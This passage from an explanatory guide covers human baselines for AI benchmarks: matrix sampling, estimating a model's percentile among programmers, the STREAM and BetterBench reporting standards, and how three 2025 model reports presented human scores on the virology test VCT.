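| Four people take all 50 tasks | 25 | 100 | $10,000 |

Suppose one person takes task blocks A and B, and another takes C and D. They have no tasks in common, but other people take B and C, A and D, and so on. If those people generally do worse on C and D, a score of 50% on C and D is more impressive than 50% on A and B.

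With 200 answers, the group's average should be within about 5 points of what the same ten people would have averaged on all 50 tasks. One person's result is much less certain. Someone who solves 10 of 20 tasks has a Wilson interval from 30% to 70%, or about a fifth narrower if we care only about these 50 tasks. We also learn little about individual tasks, since only four people try each one.

Scores based on only some of the tasks also exaggerate how much people differ. If people's true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck with the tasks adds error with a standard deviation of about 10, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 22. PISA and NAEP can correct for this with statistical models because they test thousands of pupils. NAEP doesn't report scores for individual pupils.

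To reduce chance differences in difficulty between blocks of tasks, the designer can sort the tasks by how often existing models solve them and assign them to the blocks in turn. This balances the blocks only roughly, because different tasks are hard for people and for models.

Matrix sampling is most useful for a reference group. If the ten people are a random sample of a company's engineers, and engineers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is about 7 points. Testing four engineers on everything costs the same and gives a standard error of 10 points.

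It works less well for hand-picked reference people, because their individual scores matter. The designer could spend another $1,500 per person to give the whole test to one or two people likely to score close to the model.

### From ten results to a percentile

Here are invented results for ten people who each attempted 20 tasks. The ten include the competitive coder and the person with one coding class from our earlier example.

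| Person | Estimated percentile (range) | Tasks solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught, a few months | 25 (10–45) | 3 |
| One coding class | 30 (15–50) | 4 |
| Computer science student | 50 (30–65) | 6 |
| Data analyst | 55 (35–70) | 7 |
| Web developer, 2 years | 60 (45–75) | 9 |
| Developer, 8 years | 75 (60–85) | 8 |
| Developer, 10 years | 85 (70–93) | 13 |
| Senior engineer | 90 (80–96) | 11 |
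| Competitive coder | 98 (90–99.9) | 16 |
| Contest finalist | 99.9 (99–99.99) | 19 |

With two people we drew a line between them. With ten, the designer can convert the placements to z-scores and fit a line through all the points by least squares:

score = 32.3 + 21.5z

A model that scores 60% has a z-score of about 1.29, which puts it at the 90th percentile. The line also puts the median programmer at 32%. The ten people average 48%, so reporting only that average as "human performance" would make programmers look much better at these tasks than they probably are.

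The model would be at the 76th percentile if every placement were at the bottom of its range, and at the 97th if every placement were at the top. That range is hardly narrower than the one we got from two people when only the coder's placement was in doubt. As with judges who estimate scores, more people help only if the errors in their placements differ. For example, a designer who underrates most programmers will place all ten people too high.

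The designer can quickly check the method by predicting the last person's score from the other nine results before that person takes the test. Suppose the developer with ten years' experience goes last. The line fitted to the other nine results predicts 53%, and the developer scores 65%. This 12-point error is no cause for concern, because luck typically causes an error of about 11 points on a 20-task test. If the developer had scored 10%, the designer would have to ask whether the placement was wrong, the line was a bad fit, or the developer had given up.

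One successful prediction is weak evidence, so the designer should then leave out each of the other people in turn and check how well the remaining nine predict that person's score. These predictions show the typical size of the errors, though they aren't blind and can't reveal an error that all the placements share.

Finally, the designer should publish a table like this one that includes anyone who dropped out. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that benchmark makers must report all the data they collect. With ten people, though, a detailed description may identify someone. The designer should ask for consent before the test, when nobody knows who will do badly, and describe people broadly enough that colleagues can't recognise them.

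### Two reporting standards

STREAM covers developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, but its rules on human baselines would also work for a coding test. A report earns half a point on each item for meeting the minimum and a full point for also meeting the further requirements.

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | Number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
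| Human results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for the choice of statistics, and differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and the time people actually spent |
| No baseline: reason | A brief explanation | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| No baseline: alternative | Another way to interpret the score | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

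The requirement to report uncertainty is useful because it can let readers estimate where a model would rank among individual experts. In the example entry, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If the interval reflects how much the experts differed, a reader can calculate a standard deviation of about 19 points. Crawford and Howell's test would then put a model that scores 80% at about the 82nd percentile of such experts. Individual scores would be better still, because they would show whether the test's assumption of a bell curve is reasonable.

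A developer without a human baseline has several alternatives. It can show that a stronger model from another company scores higher on the same test, but STREAM warns that each new model can look acceptable beside the last one while all of them become more dangerous. The developer can also ask experts what score would worry them. In STREAM's example, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds of discussion that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. Such thresholds may be useful for a safety decision, but they don't show how many people could reach those scores.

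The second standard, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), is for benchmark makers. It lists 46 criteria, one of which is human performance. A benchmark gets 15 points if its makers report how people scored and explain how they obtained the figure, including whether the people were average or expert. It gets 10 points for a figure without an explanation, 5 for a passing mention, and none if the makers neither give a figure nor explain why it doesn't apply.

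The criterion gives points for reporting human performance, regardless of the quality of the data. MATH would presumably get all 15 points for its six students, and a benchmark with a thousand randomly chosen participants couldn't get more. The criterion also has little effect on a benchmark's design score. It is one of 14 equally weighted design criteria, so going from 0 to 15 points on it raises that score by about 1.1 out of 15.

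STREAM, too, assesses only the reporting. A developer could get full credit for a poor baseline, although readers could at least see what was wrong with it.

### What three model reports said about people

A benchmark's human scores are little help if developers leave them out when reporting a model's result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the virology test VCT. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human score for it, but Google DeepMind didn't. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its model's results.

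Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six benchmarks in the report. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three, and the difference on the other three may have been within the margin of error. Google DeepMind could have given most of this context by citing a few published scores.

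Copying has its own risk, as the corrected chart shows. The virologists had to pick every correct option on VCT, while Gemini had to pick only one, a mismatch that Reed and colleagues note in their caption. The format matters a lot, because o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one. The easier version also hid progress from o1 to o3, since o1 had scored 59% on it too, but only 35% on the harder one. The conclusion that Gemini beats most virologists on VCT still holds, because SecureBio tested both in the same format, but a reader might have no such check for another benchmark.

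No report came close to meeting the whole STREAM standard. The best-documented evaluations in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports at least partly met 11 of the criteria that applied to them, and the best in Google DeepMind's report met 5. All three reports were published before STREAM, so these results reflect developers' usual reporting rather than their compliance with the standard. Reed and colleagues also picked companies that already published a lot, so other companies may well have disclosed less.

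Reporting shows signs of improvement. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's later model card for its gpt-oss models includes, with the scores on the rewritten ProtocolQA questions, the number and qualifications of the scientists who answered them, which is the minimum under the standard's first item.

### A sample entry

For our invented coding benchmark, a developer could report the following:

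> The model solved 30 of 50 tasks (60%, 95% interval 46–72%), with one attempt at each. We recruited ten programmers from a coding class, three companies and a contest site. Each attempted 20 of the same tasks, and they averaged 48%. They had ten hours, one attempt per task and internet access but no AI, and we paid them $100 an hour plus bonuses. We chose them to differ in skill, so 48% is not a typical programmer's score. Based on placements we made before testing, we estimate that the model is at the 90th percentile of people who wrote code in the past year (plausible range 76th to 97th). The appendix lists each person's background, placement and score.
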